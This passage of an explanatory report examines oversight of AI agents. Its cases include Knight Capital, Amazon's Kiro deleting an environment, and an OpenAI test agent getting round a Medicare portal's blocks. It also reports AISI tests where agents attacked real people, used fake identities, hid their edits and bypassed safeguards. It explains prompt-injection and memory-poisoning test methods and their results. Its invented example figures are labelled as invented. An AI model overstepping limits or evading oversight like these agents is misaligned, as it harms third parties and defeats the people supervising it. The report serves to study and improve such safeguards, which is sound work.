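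The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw record of what the command did. Approval took about as long as it did without the report, but the sandbox added half a second to each command that went ahead. The cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019. The two cases were chosen to support the proposal, so they can't show how often hidden effects occur.

Such a report could also help human reviewers, since "this will delete three tables" is easier to judge than the name of a script. But the method only works for actions that software can first try on a copy. The refund shop could preview a change to its own database this way, but it can't find out whether a refund claim is honest by sending a trial payment to a stranger's card.

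## Why do organisations let agents act without a check?

Companies often let agents act without a check because they never built one, or because staff switched it off to save time. Both problems are older than AI agents. In 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because faulty trading software ran for 45 minutes with no working limit and no rule about when to disconnect it.

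### Knight Capital's missing limits

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' share orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, investigated the failure. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives its findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that signalled to this old code that an order was complete, and had not tested the old code since. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation.

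On 1 August, some customer orders carried a setting that activated the new code on seven servers and the old code on the eighth. The eighth server kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders, so 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

Knight had a chance to catch the error before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and an error in the old code. Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight had not designed as alerts and which staff generally did not read when they arrived.

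Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected this limit to the software that sent orders, so exceeding it did not stop them, and the monitoring screen did not display it. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. If these positions had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million in about one second, too fast for a person watching a screen to enforce the limit.

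The company also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. Its engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

Knight had a warning ten months earlier, when staff left test data in a trading system and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not check whether others could also send erroneous orders. OpenAI's response to the alert of 5 July 2026 was similarly narrow.

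No language model was involved at Knight. An agent in the router's place might have detected that the orders were already complete, but if it had reported this by email, people might not have acted on the message, just as nobody acted on the other 97.

### What companies measure

A company's accounts include the cost of reviews but not the losses they prevent. Suppose the refund shop pays for 50 reviews a day at $5 each, and the reviewers stop three wrong payments of $140. The shop spends $250 and saves $420, but only the $250 is recorded, as wages, so a manager looking for savings could easily cut the reviews. To measure their benefit, the shop would have to record what the agent proposed and what the reviewer decided, then establish which was right.

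Productivity figures are much easier to collect. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use Claude Code's automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes. It doesn't report whether more of those changes were faulty. The comparison also can't show how much of the difference comes from the mode, because more productive programmers may have been more likely to adopt it.

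Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers have the same bias. Developers judge agents by speed, accuracy and the amount of work completed, and treat human oversight as separate from the quality of the system. Oversight then falls to users. Companies tell them to check the output but rarely give them the means to do so.

Many users turn the checks off. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips approval prompts. Some 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system. Almost half had written their own rules to let certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed anything that ran through a general programming language such as Python, which in practice is close to allowing every command.

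The 62% figure is easy to misread because it counts a person who clicked "don't ask again" once the same as one who never sees a prompt. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a small number of heavy users could account for much of it, and some of those users may have been working in isolated environments with little to damage. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace prompts with an automated check. Even so, human reviewers can't spot a dangerous command in a session where they are never shown one.

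Independent evidence supports a similar conclusion about individual users but is less informative about companies. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, even programmers who reviewed code carefully often approved actions without close review. Of the 30 leading agents in the MIT AI Agent Index, which Huang cites, 25 disclosed no internal safety evaluations and 23 had no third-party testing. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, but a company that buys one of these agents will still have little evidence for deciding which of the agent's actions need a check.

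Huang also repeats a claim that nearly 80% of organisations using autonomous AI cannot trace in real time what it is doing. The essay gives no sample or method for that figure, so it is much weaker evidence than the survey or the index.

### Amazon's outage and the meaning of "user error"

In December 2025, a service run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), failed after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said Kiro had decided it was best to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

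Amazon disputed the newspaper's account in a public statement. It attributed the interruption to "user error", a role with the wrong permissions, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected only a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage.

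The two accounts of the December event are largely compatible. A role with excessive permissions explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, but its statement doesn't cover whether an engineer would have chosen deletion as the solution.

The two descriptions call for different remedies. If the problem was the role, Amazon should narrow its permissions, which would protect the service from careless engineers as well as agents. If the problem was Kiro's decision, correcting one role would not stop the agent from making a similar choice wherever it is still allowed to delete things. Amazon would then need to require approval for deletions or train the agent to ask.

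Amazon went beyond correcting the role and introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, so a second person now has to agree. According to The Decoder, Kiro previously had the same permissions as a human operator, with no such requirement. The new review is similar to the check by a second technician that Knight lacked, and it should help with either cause, provided the second person examines the request.

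"User error" also blames individuals for an organisational decision, since the engineers did not decide on their own that AWS could do without mandatory peer review. They were also under pressure to use such tools. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were tracking adoption closely. There is no evidence that this target caused the outage. But Amazon was measuring how much its staff used the agent, and usage figures don't measure how well staff supervised it.

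Both sides' evidence has limits. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the permissions. A published log of what Kiro proposed, what the engineers saw and what they approved would settle much of the dispute.

### Twelve weeks from breach to warning

A person who learns of an agent's mistake also has to decide whom to tell and when. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI intended the model to answer such questions from published statistics.

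The agent first tried to reach non-public data at a national health institute but failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way around the blocks, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It ran commands on the portal's server, copied internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, and Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

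The agent should have stopped and reported the refusals. People caused the later delays. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs those delays from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach |
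| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's staff found the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed that the portal was vulnerable |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach |

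OpenAI took up to eight weeks to discover the breach, and did so only because it was re-examining old test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Better monitoring could have shortened that delay. But for the next four weeks, OpenAI knew what had happened and had not told the agency. It attributed this second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

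OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave the same reason at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI had already apologised for its response.

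Even with the extra weeks, OpenAI's account was incomplete. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but according to IT-Online, it later stated that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. An early notice with a promise of updates would have done OpenAI little harm and given the agency about four more weeks to close the hole.

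Companies sometimes have good reason to delay publishing the details of a security flaw, but that doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the organisation that has to fix it. OpenAI's framework for public reports puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. A company that stays silent in such a case may avoid any embarrassment, which is a strong argument for a legal duty to report. The Australian government is considering such a duty, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome one. But a duty to report would not have fixed the way reports were received. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, acknowledged that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it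 attracted hoaxes.

OpenAI has promised to notify affected organisations immediately and keep them updated, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It is also searching its records back to November 2025 for similar cases, which costs more than $500,000 a day. This suggests how expensive it can be to check agents' actions only afterwards.

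### What the law requires

A law can require human review of an agent's decisions without requiring the review to catch errors. The European Union's AI Act requires more than a person's presence, but it sets no measurable standard for the result. Its main rules on oversight cover systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and education. Most coding agents would fall outside these rules, as would the shop's refund agent.

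Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. Under Article 26, a company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

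A company could satisfy much of this on paper and still have reviewers who miss most errors. Mitchell and colleagues point out that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at every decision. Huang adds that Article 14 doesn't specify whether oversight should apply to single operations or to their combined result. The Act is more specific about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but this rule doesn't set how accurate they must be.

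These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

#### Decisions made solely by a machine

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

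The article covers only decisions made solely by machines, but under guidance from European data protection authorities, a company can't avoid it just by having an employee click "approve" on each one. The human involvement has to be meaningful, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. This is closer to requiring an effective review, though the company still doesn't have to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

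In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the article. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. A lender had refused someone a loan, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score automatically is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

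Having a person at the end of an agent's process may therefore not be enough. If a bank's agent recommends refusing a loan and staff almost always follow its advice, a court might treat the recommendation as the decision. The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, so courts could treat a recommendation within a single bank differently. Frequent agreement alone doesn't prove that staff are careless, and the bank could support its case by recording what evidence each reviewer examined and when they overruled the agent.

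California's 2026 law on firing decisions deals with employers that rely on AI alone. The effect of such a rule depends on how much a person must do before the decision no longer counts as the machine's alone. An earlier California bill, SB 7, would have required employers relying mainly on an automated system to have a human reviewer examine its output and gather other relevant information, such as personnel files or colleagues' assessments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in October 2025. Requiring reviewers to consult separate evidence would make it harder for them to approve a dismissal without looking into it, but it would not ensure that they judged the evidence well.

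#### A rule that demanded effective controls

Knight's failure shows that a stricter rule may not be enough. American brokers already had to maintain controls "reasonably designed" to prevent erroneous orders, review them regularly and have their chief executive certify them each year. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the loss. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the SEC found that this did not certify that the controls themselves complied.

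Knight's compliance staff had also assessed the controls, but they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that these worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A company could make the same mistake with an agent if it checks that approval prompts appear but never tests whether people reject harmful actions when prompted.

### Choices an organisation controls

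An organisation can improve its escalations without waiting for better models or clearer laws. One inexpensive step is to make a named person responsible for each approval queue and each type of alert, with a deputy to cover absences. At Knight, 97 messages went to a group in which nobody was responsible for acting on them. The SEC concluded that a procedure for including such messages in the company's monitoring could have prevented the loss.

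The case for named owners rests on incidents like this rather than on experiments comparing a named owner with a shared inbox. Having someone on duty isn't enough. OpenAI's staff responded to the alert of 27 June but let the test continue. An owner therefore also needs the authority to stop the agent and clear instructions about when to do so.

The evidence for limits by type of action is somewhat better, because the rules that Waghmare and Sufi tested flagged every identifiable harmful action in recorded attacks. Software that the agent cannot override has to enforce these limits. Written instructions against destructive actions did not stop PocketOS's agent, and Knight's $2 million limit failed because no software enforced it. Knight also needed a limit on the total, because each of its 4 million trades was small. The refund shop could cap what its agent pays out per day as well as per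 claim.

Anthropic has added limits of this kind to Claude Code's automatic mode. It designed the mode's check never to approve certain actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. To take such an action, a user must leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. An organisation can add its own forbidden actions and set the default mode for all its staff, so the decision need not depend on each programmer's patience with prompts. Anthropic publishes no separate figures on how much harm these limits prevent.

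Each escalation also needs a deadline based on how quickly the harm grows. A refund claim can safely wait until the next working day. OpenAI's new 30-minute deadline for dismissing an alert is a great improvement on leaving a test running for two weeks. But Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so a 30-minute deadline there would have allowed a loss of about $300 million. When harm can grow faster than a person can respond, software has to stop the process before anyone investigates.

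The organisation must then decide what happens if the deadline passes without an answer. If the agent has not yet acted, the safe default is usually not to act, so the refund shop would leave the claim unpaid and tell the customer when to expect a decision. A process already running is harder to handle. Abruptly stopping an agent halfway through moving a database could leave the records split between two systems. The agent's developers would need to build in safe stopping points and have it continue only to the next one.

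The AI Act's requirement that a person be able to stop the system safely covers part of this, but it doesn't cover what the system does when nobody responds. There is also the least evidence about defaults. Anthropic and OpenAI have described some of their rules for stopping agents, but they haven't published how often a deadline passes unanswered or how much harm a default prevents. The refund shop could test its own rule by sending made-up claims to an unstaffed queue over a weekend and then checking whether the agent paid any.

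## How are agent pipelines tested adversarially, and what do the tests find?

Testers score an agent's tool calls and the changes those calls made, whereas they test a chatbot by reading what it writes. They do this because an agent's reply can be right even when its actions are wrong. For example, the refund agent tested by Baek and colleagues promised a customer that a supervisor would contact her, but it didn't tell any supervisor.

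The order of the calls matters too. Bousetouane (2026), in *ProofAgent Harness*, argues that agents fail over a sequence of messages and actions, so tests that judge single outputs miss some failures. For example, the online shop's refund agent has good reasons to look up a customer's address and send emails, but an email to a stranger straight after the lookup may leak the address.

### The steps of a test

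Testers first write down what the agent may do alone, what it must hand over and what it must never do. In the refund shop, the agent needs a supervisor's approval before paying a claim from an account with three refunds in the past 90 days. Testers need rules like this to judge afterwards whether a payment was a failure.

Testers also have to tell the agent what limits they intend. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cyber test in which agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. According to OpenAI, which supplied one of the models, the instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists that gap among the reasons why some agents targeted real people.

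The next step is to build a sandbox. The shop's sandbox would contain a copy of the order database, a payment tool that records each call without moving money, and a script that stands in for the supervisor. The payment tool has to return realistic confirmations, because an agent may behave differently if its inputs reveal that the payments are fake.

Each scenario then needs a customer's message, an account history and any documents the agent will read. Some scenarios should require a hand-over, and others should be near copies that don't, such as the same message from an account with only one refund. If every scenario required a hand-over, an agent that escalated everything would get a perfect score.

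Testers run each scenario many times because a model can respond differently to the same input. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, note that an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack works, comes from one session and may not be reproducible. If an agent fails a scenario 20% of the time, a single run will probably miss the problem, while ten runs have an 89% chance of revealing it.

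Software can score tests for skipped escalations by searching the log for a payment with no earlier approval from a supervisor. A person or a second model must judge other failures, such as misleading a customer.

Finally, the developers fix the failures, and the testers repeat the test with scenarios the developers have not seen. Reusing the old scenarios would show only that the agent now handles those cases.

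### A small test of the refund agent

Suppose the shop writes 48 scenarios and runs each ten times. In 24 of them the customer has had three recent refunds, so the agent should hand over the claim. The other 24 are near copies in which the agent should settle the claim alone. Both halves contain four scenarios for each of these situations:

- **Plain claim:** nothing unusual happens.
- **Ambiguity:** the customer's refunds are spread over two accounts with slightly different names.
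- **Pressure:** the customer is angry and wants the money within the hour.
- **Blocked path:** the hand-over tool returns an error, so the agent should leave a claim unpaid if it needs a supervisor.
- **False authority:** the customer writes that a supervisor has already approved the refund by phone.
- **Prompt injection:** small print on the receipt tells the agent to skip the review.

Only false authority and prompt injection involve an attacker. The other situations test whether the agent stays within its boundary when nobody is trying to deceive it. ImpasseBench, the set of deliberately broken coding environments described earlier, is a much larger test of blocked paths.

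The results in this table are invented. Each situation has 40 runs that call for a hand-over and 40 that don't.

| Situation | Hand-overs skipped | Miss rate | Unnecessary hand-overs | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain claim | 2 | 5% | 1 | 2.5% |
| Ambiguity | 14 | 35% | 6 | 15% |
| Pressure | 8 | 20% | 3 | 7.5% |
| Blocked path | 18 | 45% | 2 | 5% |
| False authority | 10 | 25% | 4 | 10% |
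| Prompt injection | 4 | 10% | 8 | 20% |
| All | 56 of 240 | 23.3% | 24 of 240 | 10% |

Here the miss rate describes the agent's own decision to escalate. Testing only the two attacks would have given the shop a miss rate of 17.5% without revealing that the agent performs worst when the hand-over tool is broken. The prompt injections caused few skipped hand-overs, but they led the agent to treat claims it should have paid as suspicious.

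The overall miss rate of 23.3% doesn't predict how often the agent will fail in actual use, because the test weighted all six situations equally. If 90% of the claims that need a supervisor were plain and each of the other five situations made up 2%, the miss rate would be 7.2%.

The shop should also count the failures in each scenario. The 14 failures under ambiguity could include all ten runs of one scenario, which would point to a single gap in the instructions. If they were spread evenly over all four scenarios, the agent would probably have a more general problem.

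If the shop then changed the harness to hold every payment to an account with three recent refunds, this would prevent the skipped hand-overs in every situation except the ambiguous one, where neither of the two accounts has three refunds. The retest should therefore include new ways of spreading refunds, such as across two members of one household or across a customer's old and new email addresses. It should also measure false alarms again, because a harness could reach a miss rate of zero by holding every payment.

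### Attacks written by people

Early large tests relied on people to invent the attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition to attack 22 agents in 44 simulated deployments. Participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts, and more than 60,000 of them got an agent to break its rules.

That is only about one attempt in 30, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a one-in-30 chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success. When Zou and colleagues reused a selection of the strongest attacks, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

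Specialists can also find failures that arise only when several parts of a pipeline interact. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that could operate a computer for its user. The testers found two conventional security flaws, but at first thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. They then combined the flaws with an attack that took over the agent, which worked about half the time. Testing the software and the model separately could have missed this.

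### Attacks written by models

Human testers are slow and expensive, so researchers have trained models to write test scenarios. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with two steps. A model first reads the list of an agent's tools and proposes specific harms the agent could cause, such as leaking a password. It then writes several test cases for each harm, using the earlier cases to vary the actions involved and whether the danger comes from the user or from material the agent reads.

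A second model then tries to make the failed attacks work. It is given a record of the agent's actions in the previous attempt, identifies why the attack failed and rewrites it, up to three times. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote attacks on an agent running on GPT-5-mini, the attacks succeeded in 34.2% of the cases the agent had initially refused if each attempt was written from scratch, 37.8% if DeepSeek-R1 was given its own earlier attempts, and 45.6% if it was also given the agent's actions.

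Zhou and colleagues tested 16 agents with tools for tasks such as banking, travel and email. The table shows the results for their final attacking model, which has 8 billion parameters and did about as well as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The first column of results is derived from the other two.

| Model running the agents | Original case succeeded | Refused cases that succeeded after rewriting | Total |
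|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | about 50% | 49.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to put safety first | about 26% | 37.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5 | about 52% | 54.3% | 78.1% |
| o4-mini | about 66% | 64.3% | 88.0% |
| o4-mini, told to put safety first | about 46% | 50.5% | 73.1% |

Many of the harmful requests succeeded without being rewritten. Adding a short safety instruction roughly halved the success rate of the original requests against GPT-5-mini, but rewriting them reversed some of that drop. A company that tested the instruction only on the original requests would overestimate how well it works.

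These models are from 2025. Zhou and colleagues ran them at their lowest reasoning setting to save money, which may have made them easier to attack. The agents had simple simulated tools, without the large codebases or file stores that real agents use. The researchers used another model, GPT-4.1, to classify which attacks had succeeded.

The tests generated in *SIRAJ* covered more ground than a fixed benchmark, mostly because there were more of them. For each agent and type of risk, they produced an average of 28.4 different sequences of tool calls, compared with 5.8 for the benchmark, but there were 1,920 generated test cases and only 429 in the benchmark. When Zhou and colleagues cut their set to the same size, the average fell to 6.6. The extra volume is still useful because a model can easily write more tests. *SIRAJ* also outperformed a simpler generator, which averaged 15.6 sequences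 from the same number of cases as the full *SIRAJ* set, so volume doesn't explain that advantage.

#### Planting instructions that last

Some personal assistants, such as OpenClaw, keep files of instructions and memories that the harness reloads in later sessions. If an attacker gets a malicious instruction into one of these files, it can affect tasks unrelated to the original attack. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generates tests for both halves of such an attack. An "inject" test measures whether outside material can get the agent to store the instruction, and a "trigger" test starts with the instruction already stored and measures whether the agent carries it out.

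A model writes the user's task, the attack, and the files and working web pages that the agent needs. Software then rejects faulty cases, such as an attack meant to delete a file that never existed. In that case, a checker would find the file missing and count the attack as a success even if the agent had done nothing. The software also rejects cases that plant malicious text where the agent would never come across it while doing its task.

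The last check is a trial run, by default on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A case qualifies if the attack succeeds. Among 1,500 generated samples, 20.1% of the inject cases and 46.1% of the trigger cases qualified. Each successful case cost at most $0.10 to generate.

Li and colleagues selected 330 cases for a fixed benchmark and ran them on seven harnesses with four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, ran in six of the harnesses, so comparing its results across those six shows how much the harness matters.

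| Harness | Inject: attack succeeded | Inject: user's task completed | Trigger: attack succeeded | Trigger: user's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 62.0% | 76.0% | 69.3% | 81.3% |
| Nanobot | 56.7% | 73.3% | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| NemoClaw | 60.0% | 76.0% | 68.0% | 71.3% |
| ZeroClaw | 18.7% | 75.3% | 30.0% | 64.0% |
| SeClaw | 6.0% | 50.0% | 12.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code | 26.7% | 56.7% | 21.7% | 50.0% |

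The same model stored a malicious instruction in 62% of cases in one harness and 6% in another, so a company can't rely on a model's published test results if it plans to run the model in a different harness.

Li and colleagues conclude that the more secure harnesses are much less useful. That is true of SeClaw, which completed only about half the tasks, but the trade-off isn't always so severe. In the inject tests, ZeroClaw blocked most of the attacks that succeeded on OpenClaw and completed almost as many tasks.

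Attacks on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, succeeded 65% of the time in both types of test. Neither type measures a complete attack, in which the agent stores the instruction and later follows it.

Attacks from two older benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, succeeded at most 1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that those benchmarks are out of date. The older benchmarks test a different kind of agent, though, and the new one consists of attacks chosen because they had worked. Its high success rates show that the agents it tests have serious weaknesses, but they don't measure how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

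Testers should also repeat their runs, because a substantial minority of attacks that had worked in a trial run apparently failed the second time. Cases were selected by default using OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and on that same combination, attacks in the finished benchmark succeeded in 81.3% of inject tests and 90.7% of trigger tests.

### Repairing a check and testing it again

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a two-week pilot with Anthropic that took the model screening commands in Claude Code's automatic mode through a full cycle of testing and repair. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of the attacks the model had missed. Anthropic published the results.

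Anthropic's main fix was to give the check the information mentioned earlier, such as whether a destination is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

If this second set contained 1,000 attacks and the original check missed 120, the repaired check would catch 60 of those but miss about 18 that the original had caught, leaving 78 misses, or 7.8%. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure combines the new attacks with ones Anthropic had already seen. The result on the new attacks alone is better evidence that the repair works more generally.

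Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks were in either set. It also doesn't report whether the repaired check stopped more harmless actions, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from blocking more often. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted, so the 7% miss rate doesn't apply to normal use.

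#### Seventy-two scenarios, ten times each

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to test how well Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex resist prompt injection. The testers wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts per configuration. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's action would have done the user irreversible harm outside the test, for example by leaking private data or enabling fraud.

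No attack succeeded in 720 attempts against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in automatic mode, though the true success rate may still be above zero. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its own automated reviewer, succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%).

The test provides very little evidence about Claude Code's automated check, because most of the protection came from the models themselves. Without the check, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, which left almost nothing for the check to stop.

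In Codex, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol (137 of 720) succeeded without an automated reviewer. With the reviewer, about 69% fewer succeeded.

The comparison between the two companies' products has other limits. Trajectory Labs gave both products the same custom connection to a web browser, which left out safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. The testers had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, so every model in the results was tested with attacks designed for a different model. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the figures.

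### Agents that attacked without being asked

In a July 2026 test with no outside attacker, AISI gave agents a security challenge in a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full ability, AISI allowed live internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, so the conditions were quite different from those of a public product.

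Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people will install. The agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

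The maintainer did much better than the testers who approved most of Claude Code's dangerous commands, but their jobs were different. A maintainer expects to examine strangers' code and has a stake in the project, while those testers were answering routine prompts about someone else's work.

The nine runs out of 43 can't be used as a failure rate for Mythos 5. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and that agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so one bad run could make later ones more likely to go wrong.

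The test design also contributed in some runs, where a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended limits. But AISI notes that agents also crossed the boundary in runs where they had what they needed for the proper solution. It is uncertain how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. Such monitoring might have blocked the actions days earlier, and AISI is now adding it. It is also tightening network controls and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

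#### The same behaviour in a simulation

AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour without exposing real people to it, and announced the results on 28 September 2026. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the agent worked without internet access and received a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. It then found outside software to attack and created false identities to persuade a simulated reviewer.

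GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never completed an attack. AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block such activity. When it rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

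GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. It attacked more than either older model, but a test that counted only requests for permission would have ranked it as the safest of the three.

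The percentages depend partly on the simulated reviewer, because an attack could succeed only if the reviewer accepted the code. The real maintainer had refused it in July. A more sceptical simulated reviewer would have lowered all the completion rates, but the agents might have tried just as hard. AISI also warns that the models may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result.

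#### Why OpenAI's own tests looked better

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company's tests suggest that the model is significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in browsers and workplace software.

OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the simulation flagged more serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, or about once per 1,600 tasks for the newer model and once per 740 for the older one. In one flagged case, the agent changed a script to bypass a safeguard on a live system. GPT-6 Astra had fewer flags overall but searched for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

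These results are compatible with AISI's because the tests differed. OpenAI's simulation used its staff's ordinary work, where an agent can usually finish the job by legitimate means. AISI gave the models a hard security task and a record of failure, and switched off some safeguards. A model may overstep less often in everyday work and still go further when it can't find a permitted solution. OpenAI's figures are more relevant to companies that use the model for routine programming, and AISI's to those that give it difficult security work.

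### A test result that stopped a release

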